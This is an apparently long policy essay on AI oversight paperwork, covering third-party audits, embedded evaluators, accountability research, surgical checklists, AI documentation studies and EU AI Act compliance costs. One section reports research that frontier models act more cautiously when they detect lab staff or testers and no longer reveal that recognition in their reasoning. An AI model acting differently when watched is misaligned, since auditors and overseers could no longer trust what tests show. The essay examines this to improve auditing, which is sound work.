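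The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. Their review was much like a back-check in Gujarat, except that it checked a regulator. Without it, the department's one finding would have looked like evidence that the law was working.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. That seems right, but it does not show whether AI audits can work. Employers could opt out and the city barely enforced the law, so even an excellent audit would have been unlikely to achieve much.

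### Embedding evaluators in AI companies

The debate at frontier companies is now about how much access outsiders should have. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord may get a great deal of access or very little. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies to confirm that they were slowing down. He wrote that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

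Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that several people who know the field were unimpressed by Amodei's view of what was needed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called it "extremely naive". He said auditors "need access to people, primarily". He thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because neither can get anything done.

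An auditor could carefully read a page about a filter and still not realise that nobody had tried to get past it, since people rarely write down what they have not done. She could find out in a minute by asking the safety lead, but she would also need to understand the answer. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody on the audit team will be able to question some parts of the work. Most people with the knowledge to do this probably already work for AI companies.

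But Chiodo also objects to placing auditors in a company's offices, the most obvious way of giving them access to people. If they have a desk and a badge and enjoy the Friday drinks, he says, the staff become almost their friends and are harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat reforms were not designed to prevent this. Auditors there spent about three days a year at each plant, and the main threat to their honesty was money. An evaluator who spends a year at Anthropic might have no financial reason to please it and still come to see its risks much as its staff do.

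The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for decades kept its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The inspectors are government employees, so the plant cannot ask them to leave. An evaluator working at an AI company's invitation would be in a much weaker position.

Rotation also has a drawback when auditors need time to learn how a client works. Duflo and colleagues, who assigned auditors to plants for a year at a time, suggest longer assignments in such cases. A frontier developer is probably one of the hardest clients to understand, and an evaluator might have to leave after a year just as she had worked out whom to ask. Random assignment would be harder still, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in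 the first year of the experiment.

Amodei would let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information from what evaluators publish, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo argues that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because METR's reviews of risk reports reached some conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, despite the redactions. Edwards argues more convincingly that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial, not technical. A company can nearly always find a commercial reason to keep an embarrassing detail private, and readers cannot see what it has removed.

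Outside checks can lead a frontier AI company to change its conduct. An outside review in 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI extended the monitoring in response.

### When the model knows who is asking

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The back-checkers came unannounced, which made this much harder. An auditor may not be able to test an AI model unannounced, because the model can sometimes detect that an auditor is testing it.

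In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

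Embedded evaluators might get better access to a company's staff but a less typical view of its model. If they test the model from inside the company, using its accounts and tools, the model may respond as it would to the company's own staff, with whom models behave most cautiously.

Chiodo's answer is to find ways of sampling how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that having people read random conversations would be enough, since it would not let them anticipate new problems. Random reading is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A few surprise visits reveal a lot about a factory chimney because it smokes every day, but to observe rare behaviour, an auditor usually has to set up a situation that might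 provoke it. Models are most likely to detect a test when the situation is artificial.

An auditor can use customers' ordinary conversations to check how far to trust her tests. If the model refuses a certain type of request 99% of the time when she asks and 90% of the time when customers do, the tests overstate how often it refuses customers' requests. This works only for requests that customers make fairly often, and the company would have to let her see their conversations.

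## What documentation does to the people who write it

People who think paperwork displaces judgement worry about what happens while the safety lead is filling in her form, before any auditor or critic sees it. We can't tell from the complaints of doctors and ships' captains whether having to explain their decisions made those decisions better or worse, but psychologists have tested this in hundreds of experiments.

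### Who is asking, and when

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases in judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for American officials, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to improve it, people have to expect questions from an audience that they respect but whose views they do not know, and they must not feel under pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

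An earlier experiment shows why these conditions matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze, affirmative action quotas and university tuition fees. Some believed that their answers were confidential. The rest expected to explain their views on tape to another participant. Some of this second group knew that the other person was liberal, some knew that the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's politics. Some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others marked the scale first.

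Two coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. People who saw only one side of a question scored 1. Someone who wanted the death penalty for disgusting crimes but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some way of weighing those two concerns against each other.

| Expected audience | Wrote before taking a position | Wrote after taking a position |
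|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People wrote the most complex thoughts when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their listener believed. They seem to have been anticipating objections from any direction, which Tetlock and colleagues call pre-emptive self-criticism. Among people who wrote their thoughts before taking a position, those who knew their listener's politics moved towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average position was 4.80 with no audience, 5.48 for a liberal listener and 4.36 for a conservative one. People who had already taken a position mostly looked for reasons they were right.

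The result about timing applies to paperwork. Everyone who expected an audience knew about it from the start, so the difference came from when they wrote. A safety lead who approves a release on Monday and writes the page on Thursday may produce a one-sided defence even if she knew all along that she would have to write it. She may still have thought carefully on Monday. The researchers saw only what people wrote, so they could not tell whether the late writers had thought less or had just stopped mentioning their doubts, but the reader gets a less candid page either way.

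These effects were small, and even the best group averaged about 2 out of 7. The measure was also limited, since someone who sees several sides of a question can still get it wrong. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list other experiments in which accountability made people more cautious about risk or more easily distracted by uninformative details. Perhaps people hesitate to ignore a detail when someone might ask why they ignored it.

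### From the laboratory to the form

The more recent review is more encouraging. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) reviewed 266 experiments in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* and found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions, though they warn that the findings do not always carry over to public administration.

The few experiments that gave people tasks similar to their own jobs had mixed results. Accountable Governance, a research group at Utrecht University, describes one in which professional regulators judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to improve their recall and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), advertising agency staff simulated a meeting about an advertisement, and accountability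 sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. The regulators faced an ambiguous situation, while the advertising staff had a good idea of what their colleagues and bosses wanted to hear. That would explain the difference, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) think laboratory experiments make accountability look better than it is at work. In most experiments, people think more carefully when they have to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) than when they answer only for how it turns out (outcome accountability). But experimenters rarely tell participants what a good process would look like, so participants have to work it out. Companies do tell their staff, in manuals and templates, and a detailed form makes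 it very clear what reviewers want. Employees can then follow the approved steps and, if things go badly, say that they did.

Patil and colleagues add that small changes in wording may matter. Asking a writer to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" treats her as someone with something to contribute, unlike demanding that she justify or defend her views. In many experiments, people who had to explain their process got a respectful interview, while people judged on outcomes got only a bonus or a comparison with the right answer. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore come from the respectful treatment.

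*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months instead of a single session. Volunteers forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning, or on both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors across the possible outcomes, where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst. For example, if the safety lead gives a 10% chance that somebody will get round her filter within a month, and nobody does, she scores 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If somebody does, she scores 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62.

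Pooled forecasts scored 0.277 when forecasters were judged on accuracy, 0.330 when they were judged on reasoning, and 0.297 when they were judged on both (lower is better). A group that answered to nobody scored 0.411, but the researchers had recruited its members differently and had not assigned them at random. However, people judged on their reasoning were better at passing on what they knew, and other forecasters became more accurate after reading their explanations. A written record can therefore be more useful to its readers than to the person who writes it.

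Chang and colleagues admit that their process scoring was one of many possible designs. Half of the score came from other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations, and half from counts of things that accurate forecasters had done more often in the past, such as linking to sources. The researchers did not reveal what they counted. If they had, a forecaster could have raised her score by adding links. A company that publishes its documentation template creates the same opportunity, because everyone can see which boxes count.

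Judging AI staff on results would be difficult because results arrive too slowly. The forecasters judged on accuracy got a score about three times a month, but a safety lead who writes that a catastrophe is very unlikely may never learn whether she was right. She could at least be judged on smaller predictions, such as the one about the filter. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that people still find ways to look accurate. Division managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses when profits rose, delivered steady growth partly by changing the timing of shipments. A safety team could similarly fill its record with predictions that nobody could get wrong.

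### The surgical safety checklist

Researchers have measured a checklist's effect on deaths in surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has an operating team pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced it at eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. Deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item.

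Ontario then made checklists mandatory. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could easily have been due to chance. The fall in deaths, if real, meant roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they do not show that checklists are useless, but they do rule out anything like the halving reported in 2009.

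One explanation is that Ontario's teams filled in the checklist without carrying it out. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted the hospitals' own figures for how often they used the checklist (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist, 2014). A nurse can tick every box after the surgeon has started. The hospital would then count as compliant although nobody had paused, and a surgeon about to operate on the wrong knee would have had no warning.

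Ontario may also have had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was lower than the pilot hospitals' rate after it, though the patients and operations differed. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a Chilean teaching hospital, found almost 30% lower odds of death after the checklist was introduced. The study suggests that checklists may help most where standards of care are not yet high.

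Others think that how a hospital introduces a checklist matters more than the checklist itself. Scotland adopted the WHO surgical checklist as part of a national safety programme. A 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, cited in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Death rates among other patients showed no such improvement over the same years, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. The rest of the safety programme may still have caused much of the fall. In South Carolina, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues assumed that the checklist would work only if surgical teams changed their behaviour (*Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination and Implementation*). They built a twelve-part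 programme around the checklist, and each hospital that volunteered had to form a team of clinicians and executives to lead it.

Training does not guarantee success either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies. In one of them, an American study by Tillman and colleagues, surgical teams got training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths stayed at about 1%. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections after most other kinds of surgery did not clearly change.

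The 2009 study probably exaggerated the benefit, since it compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, without a control group. Ontario's study measured the effect of requiring hospitals to adopt checklists, which is different from the effect of surgeons using them. The two results are compatible if checklists help moderately when a team stops and talks, and hardly at all when somebody just ticks the boxes. This is a weaker form of Leape's explanation, and nobody can confirm it from Ontario's records, because a box ticked during a proper pause looks the same as one ticked afterwards.

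### Accountability capture

In AI companies, keeping records may change the work itself. Philip Agre, a computer scientist, argued in the 1990s that computers cannot track what people do until somebody has reorganised the activity into units a computer can record. He called this five-phase process "capture". *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies his idea to the records organisations keep so that others can hold them to account.

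Suppose the safety lead's company wants a record of how her team tests filters. In the phase Agre called analysis, somebody watches the testers and divides their work into units, such as an attempt, a result and a repair. In articulation, the company sets rules for how the units may fit together, such as that every attempt must belong to a category and every failure must lead to a repair. In imposition, managers tell the testers to work this way. In instrumentation, the company installs software that logs each attempt, and testers begin to arrange their work around what it logs. Finally, in elaboration, people store the logs, audit them, compare teams and revise the categories.

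Once a tester has to log her attempts, a morning spent following a vague hunch may leave her with nothing to enter until lunchtime. She may run twenty standard attempts instead, even though nobody told her to stop following hunches, and she will look more productive in the log.

Chappidi and colleagues illustrate the process with office attendance. Some employers recorded when staff swiped their badges at the door, so staff started swiping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant recording departures as well.

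They also surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were good. Only 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour. Some of the changes were ones a regulator would hope for. One participant said that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But when people described how their organisation had changed, the most common answer was better compliance, mentioned by seven, while four mentioned efficiency and one mentioned fairness. A company can become more compliant without making better decisions, just as it can do more of what Rae and Provan call safety work without making anyone safer.

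Twenty-three participants said that employees had tried to evade or resist the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. This single report shows that such things happen, but not how often. Others described people who became less active at work or felt depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". These reactions are easier to understand given that 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. An engineer who knows that her manager will read her records at her annual review has a reason to avoid writing anything alarming.

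These percentages are rough. Chappidi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and relied on participants' own accounts. The participants came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Even if they had been a random sample, 23 out of 100 could represent about 15% to 32% of such workers. They were mostly describing colleagues, who have good reason to hide evasion, so the true figure may be higher. Some of what they described may also have been reasonable resistance to surveillance. A test of crowding out would need to measure people's judgement before and after the records came in, which the survey did not do.

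### What happens to AI documentation in practice

Much of the work on AI documentation consists of proposed templates. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, examined 37 of these and found that only eight came with evidence from use in practice. More often, the designers had just shown that someone could fill in the template. From these and 14 other studies, Winecoff and Bogen identified four ways in which documentation is supposed to improve how companies govern AI.

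| Intended benefit | What the studies found | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Later users learn what a model or dataset is suitable for | Practitioners value this, but non-technical readers often misunderstand even simplified documents | Writers copy from old documents or leave questions blank |
| Different teams discuss risks | Many people skim the document and then arrange a conversation | A firm using another company's model may have nobody to ask |
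| People think about ethical problems | Readers notice more problems without prompting, but struggle to plan a response | Staff may have no power to change the product |
| Development becomes more careful | Mostly opinions and reasoning, with little direct measurement | Good documentation rarely helps anyone get promoted |

In a 2021 laboratory study by Boyd, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked, so a good question from a colleague might have worked as well. Neither group found it easy to decide what to do next. Boyd tested the effect of reading documentation, and there is less evidence on whether writing it makes people more careful. Shen and colleagues came closer to testing this by having Wikipedia communities deliberate about the trade-offs in a model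 and document them together. This led to better-informed decisions, but the communities took part in an organised discussion, which involves much more than filling in a form.

Winecoff and Bogen concede that little evidence directly links documentation to better governance, but they have more evidence about how documentation goes wrong. People under time pressure reuse text that describes a different system. If they write after the work is finished, they must reconstruct it from memory, which takes longer and introduces errors. Some state that bias is not relevant to their project because they misunderstand how bias could arise. In a study by Bhat and colleagues, practitioners who used a separate documentation tool made more mistakes and noted fewer ethical considerations than those whose tool was part of the software they already worked in.

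Staff often ask to automate as much of the documentation as possible. But software cannot log the managers' reasons for approving a release, and an AI model asked to draft those reasons may produce ones that neither manager had. Winecoff and Bogen worry that the parts people must write by hand, which matter most for managing risk, are therefore the most likely to go out of date.

Published model cards have many gaps. Under 30% of the cards that Liang and colleagues studied in 2024 contained evaluation results, according to Winecoff and Bogen. Many listed no limitations or unsuitable uses. Pepe and colleagues found that some public documentation gave the wrong licence, so a firm could break the terms without knowing.

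Anyone can publish a model on a site such as Hugging Face, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest companies. They also predate the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53. A legal requirement will probably make cards more complete, because officials can easily spot a blank field, but it may do much less to improve the thought behind them. Studies that count completed fields can't measure that thought, because the compliance officer with the template would fill in every field.

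### Thought and form-filling

This evidence gives some support to both the critics and the supporters of paperwork. Having to explain a decision sometimes makes people think harder, but the conditions under which it does are uncommon in corporate compliance. Staff usually write the document late, for a manager or lawyer whose wishes they know, on a form that makes the acceptable answer obvious. The experiments suggest that people in this position will conform or defend themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this on the staff who approve AI models, so the claim that documentation makes their judgement worse is inferred from studies of other people doing other tasks.

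Timing should be the easiest condition to change. As with safety cases, a document that engineers start after finishing the design comes too late to influence it. The EU requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, but engineers can meet that deadline and still start writing after the design is finished.

It is harder to keep the audience's views unknown. Regulators need standard fields, and a company will soon learn which answers cause no trouble. The safety lead also knows that the product manager wants to release the model. She might think harder if she expected questions from an experienced tester on another team who had no stake in the release, might object to anything, and was chosen after she had written her page. The tester would have to read the page and reply, because if nobody ever does, the safety lead will learn that she can write whatever she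 likes.

Boxes work better than open questions for facts that somebody can check on the spot. When a surgical team stops to confirm the patient's name, a written justification would only delay the operation. Boxes are much less suitable for a question such as how many failures to accept, which the team has to decide and may prefer to decide after seeing the result. Four failures in 300 seemed tolerable to two managers who were about to release the model. If the safety lead had written before the test that three would be too many, she would have had to explain why four were acceptable.

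## What the requirements cost and whether they keep pace

If the safety lead has to set a limit before the test and then answer questions from a tester on another team, the company pays for two people's time and may have to delay its model's release by a few days. People who complain about paperwork seldom estimate such costs. The European Commission had to do so when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and critics have disputed its figures ever since.

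### The Commission's estimates

Most of the figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies while the Commission was still drafting the Act. The researchers split each requirement into tasks, estimated how many minutes a "normally efficient" firm would spend on each, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. They estimated that record-keeping for one AI product would take 2,231 minutes, or about 37 hours, including three and a half hours to document how engineers had programmed and trained the system and 13 to protect confidential information. Adding a twentieth of a data officer's time brought the total to €4,390. The duties on training data would cost another €2,763.

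In its summary, the Commission put the direct cost of complying at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year, and the cost of verifying compliance at €3,000 to €7,500. These figures appear in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a file from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's work. The file also contains the board's negative opinion on an early version of the assessment.

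Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, got a much larger number from the same study. He wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The study's researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had apparently applied their 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. They had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that firms already did some of the required work.

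That reply deals with the €31 billion but not really with the €400,000. CEPS confirmed that a firm without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for controlling its own work, might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission left this cost out. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff argued including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission excluded some costs that its own supporting study had included, and that Mueller's think tank had missed this difference.

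The Commission may have been right about most companies, but the exceptions are likely to be start-ups, which can least afford the expense. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, made this objection and added that nobody knew what share of AI systems would be high-risk. Companies also told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low. That was a fair criticism, but at €100 an hour the 37 hours of record-keeping would still cost only about €3,700, and the quality management system matters far more to the total cost.

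### A small firm and a large one

The table compares two invented firms, neither of which has a quality management system. The small firm has 15 employees and sells one high-risk product, while the large firm sells 20. The table uses CEPS's lowest set-up cost for the small firm and the highest for the large one.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €2 billion |
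| Setting up the system | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Maintaining it for five years | €357,000 | €357,000 |
| Average cost per year | €110,000 | €137,400 |
| Share of revenue | 5.5% | 0.007% |
| Cost per product per year | €110,000 | €6,870 |

Even if the large firm's system cost ten times as much, it would take less than 0.1% of revenue. Maintenance alone would occupy slightly more than one full-time employee at the salary the study assumed for a data officer. The small firm has only 15 people, and the one it assigns may be the engineer who would otherwise have tested the product. But a small maker of medical devices probably already has a quality management system and would pay much less.

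A fixed cost like this can also lead small firms to sell out or avoid high-risk uses. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that counting only compliance costs misses these market effects and any gain in consumer trust.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU amended the AI Act before most of these costs fell due. The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, and national governments agreed to them two weeks later. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postpones the duties for AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

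The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the authorities were the bigger problem, because a company can show compliance without the standards but the law cannot work without someone to enforce it. If she is right, the postponement is better evidence of how well governments had prepared than of whether companies could have done the paperwork.

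The Omnibus also simplified some duties. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, may use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and the outside bodies that assess systems must accept it. All small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified quality management system, an option previously open only to the very smallest. Employers must help their staff learn about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

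The shorter form still has to cover every element on the original list, and the duties to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight remain. Makers of general-purpose models got no similar postponement. Neither did banks that use chatbots, which had to start disclosing this to customers in August (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Lawmakers also kept a duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, although it is used in a high-risk area, must still enter it in an EU database, with fewer details than before. The Commission estimated that abolishing this duty would have saved companies across Europe at most €148,500 a year in total. With the database, the EU will know who has claimed an exemption. New York City has no such register for hiring tools, so Wright's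 students could not tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

### Whether the delay helped

Industry got the extra time it wanted, and KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, had called the proposed changes "meaningful steps". But *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies still complained that the EU's wider effort to cut regulation was too slow, too costly and too complicated, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

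Consumer groups had warned that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance, and The Good Lobby, a civil society group, wrote that "a delay is not a solution". A firm that had built its quality management system by the summer of 2026 gained less from the delay than a competitor that had done nothing, which may make both less likely to prepare early for the next deadline. A rejected job applicant also has to wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already judged necessary.

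The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as "overly simplistic and one-sided". The estimate for the delay supports this criticism. The Commission asked 44 companies how much more compliance would cost without finished standards, and two-fifths of the answers gave no figure. It calculated an average increase of 34%, apparently by counting those answers as no increase. Leaving them out would have given about 57%. It then applied the 34% to its 2021 cost figures and concluded that waiting would save €68 million to €204 million a year. It did not subtract anything for harm the duties might have prevented.

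In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Omnibus postponed the deadline without fixing the law. She says the standards are unfinished and are meant to cover fields as different as health care and policing, and that too few outside bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may still not know in December 2027. She adds that uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time", which fits the two firms above.

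Raposo objects that the demands are both unclear and excessive. Extra time could resolve the lack of clarity if the standards and assessors become available, but it would not make the demands less excessive. The shorter form and simpler quality system may help small firms somewhat, though nobody knows how much. The Commission guessed that simpler documents would save a mid-sized company about €2,000 per high-risk system, which is little compared with the cost of a new quality management system.

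### Reviews and releases

For a frontier developer, €400,000 is trivial, and delay costs far more. Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to add 10%, or about $42 million a month. Four person-months of outside review, roughly what the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent, might cost $120,000. Holding the release for three months during the review would cost about $125 million in lost sales. The company would readily pay for the review but not want to delay the release for it, which helps explain why reviews tend to appear after release.

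A late review may describe a model that the company has already replaced. If a review appears three months after a model's release and the company releases a new model every four months, the review is current for one month in four. If the company releases a new model every two months, a three-month review is out of date before it appears. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was already out of date when it appeared in May.

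The DeepMind review took three months mainly because its six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week. Working full-time, they could have done the same work in about three weeks, and the review would have been current for about four-fifths of a four-month interval. This is somewhat optimistic, because reviewers also have to wait for answers and new test results. Someone would also have to pay them to be available when the model was ready. Still, a shortage of available experts is easier to fix than a review that inherently takes three months.

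Reviewers can also start before release, on a nearly finished model. They then depend on the developer not to change much in the last few weeks.

### When the model changes

Suppose the company retrains the model behind the safety lead's filter. Her page records that 4 of 300 attempts gave usable help, but that result came from the old model, which is no longer in use. Her reasons for trusting the filter may still hold, or the new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways the filter does not recognise. She can change the name and date on the page in a minute, but she has to repeat the test to find out whether the page is still accurate.

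Companies raised a similar problem when the Commission consulted them on record-keeping. They said that training a model involves many versions, settings and datasets, which would be hard to capture in conventional records. Documenting every experiment in full would be wasteful, but if engineers document only the released version, a later reader may not learn what they tried and rejected.

A law also has to define how much change makes old paperwork invalid. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design undergoes a "significant change", in which case all the duties apply. The exemption spares companies from reconstructing old records, but it gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning the product, even where a redesign would make it safer. It also encourages them to describe changes as insignificant.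 Google at first made a similar argument about its Deep Think update.

### Documents written by AI

An AI model could write the documents faster, but by the Commission's figures this would not save much money. Describing how a system works and how engineers built it accounted for about 18 of the 37 hours of record-keeping, so a model that did all of this would save the firm less than €600 per product. Testing under the training-data duties took another 28 hours, which using a model to write the documents would not reduce.

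In 2024, Jiarui Liu and colleagues built an AI program that writes model cards from existing documents about a model, and judged its cards more complete and faithful than cards written by people. But such a program can report only what somebody has already recorded. It could turn the safety lead's test results into a fluent paragraph about the filter even though nobody had tried to get past it, whereas a blank field would at least have prompted someone to ask.

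The safety lead may also think less if she only has to approve a draft. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety documents. The nearest evidence is a small 2025 MIT study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. Most of the ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just finished, and few of the others did. The safety lead has more at stake when approving a release than volunteers do when writing essays, so she may pay closer attention. But if she cannot remember what her page says, she will have little to tell a colleague who asks about it six months later.

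It seems safer to have AI question a document that a person has written. Usman Gohar and colleagues tried this in 2024 on safety cases for two systems, and the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Software is also good at the checks that tired people skip. It could have counted the open hazards in the unread Nimrod reports within seconds, though someone would still have had to act on the count. A model may also miss the same things when it checks a document as when it writes one. This is a particular concern when the document is about that model, as when Claude reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude.

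Easier drafting makes more work for readers. At two minutes a page, a regulator can read forty one-page release records in 80 minutes. If each company uses a model to expand its record to thirty pages, she needs 40 hours. She could ask another model for summaries, but then it may be that neither she nor the company's safety lead has read the full document.

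## Design principles and the evidence for each

Documentation should make clear which decision it is meant to support. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could not tell which decision it was for, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers always ask. Other proposals for better documentation also start with the decision and then work out what people need to record about it.

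### Decision records

In the most detailed proposal, Rosenbacke and colleagues want an AI company to write a record before it acts on any consequential decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would add the outcome later. A safety lead who writes the record before approving a release does not yet have a decision to defend. In Tetlock's experiments, people who wrote before taking a position were less one-sided, though the effects were small and the questions were political.

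The time required depends on how many decisions a company has to record. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and Rosenbacke and colleagues also want records of earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. At two hours each, 200 records would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. A company would probably do better to start with the few decisions that are hardest to reverse.

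Every record would name an owner with the authority to decide. A critic whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead would challenge it, and the record would show whether the owner accepted the objection, overrode it or ignored it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection this critic needs to that of workers on a Toyota assembly line, who can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. If something later went badly wrong, a review would examine whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, admitted uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and not retaliated against the critic. Owners who expect blame for every bad outcome may avoid risky decisions, much as some surgeons turn away very sick patients to keep their death rates low.

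The support for naming owners and protecting critics is mostly analogy. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the flight recorder, but describes them as illustrations, not as evidence that they would work in AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. In the forecasting experiment, judging people on accuracy worked better than judging their reasoning. That finding is a difficulty for their argument, though a safety lead's results are much harder to score than a forecaster's.

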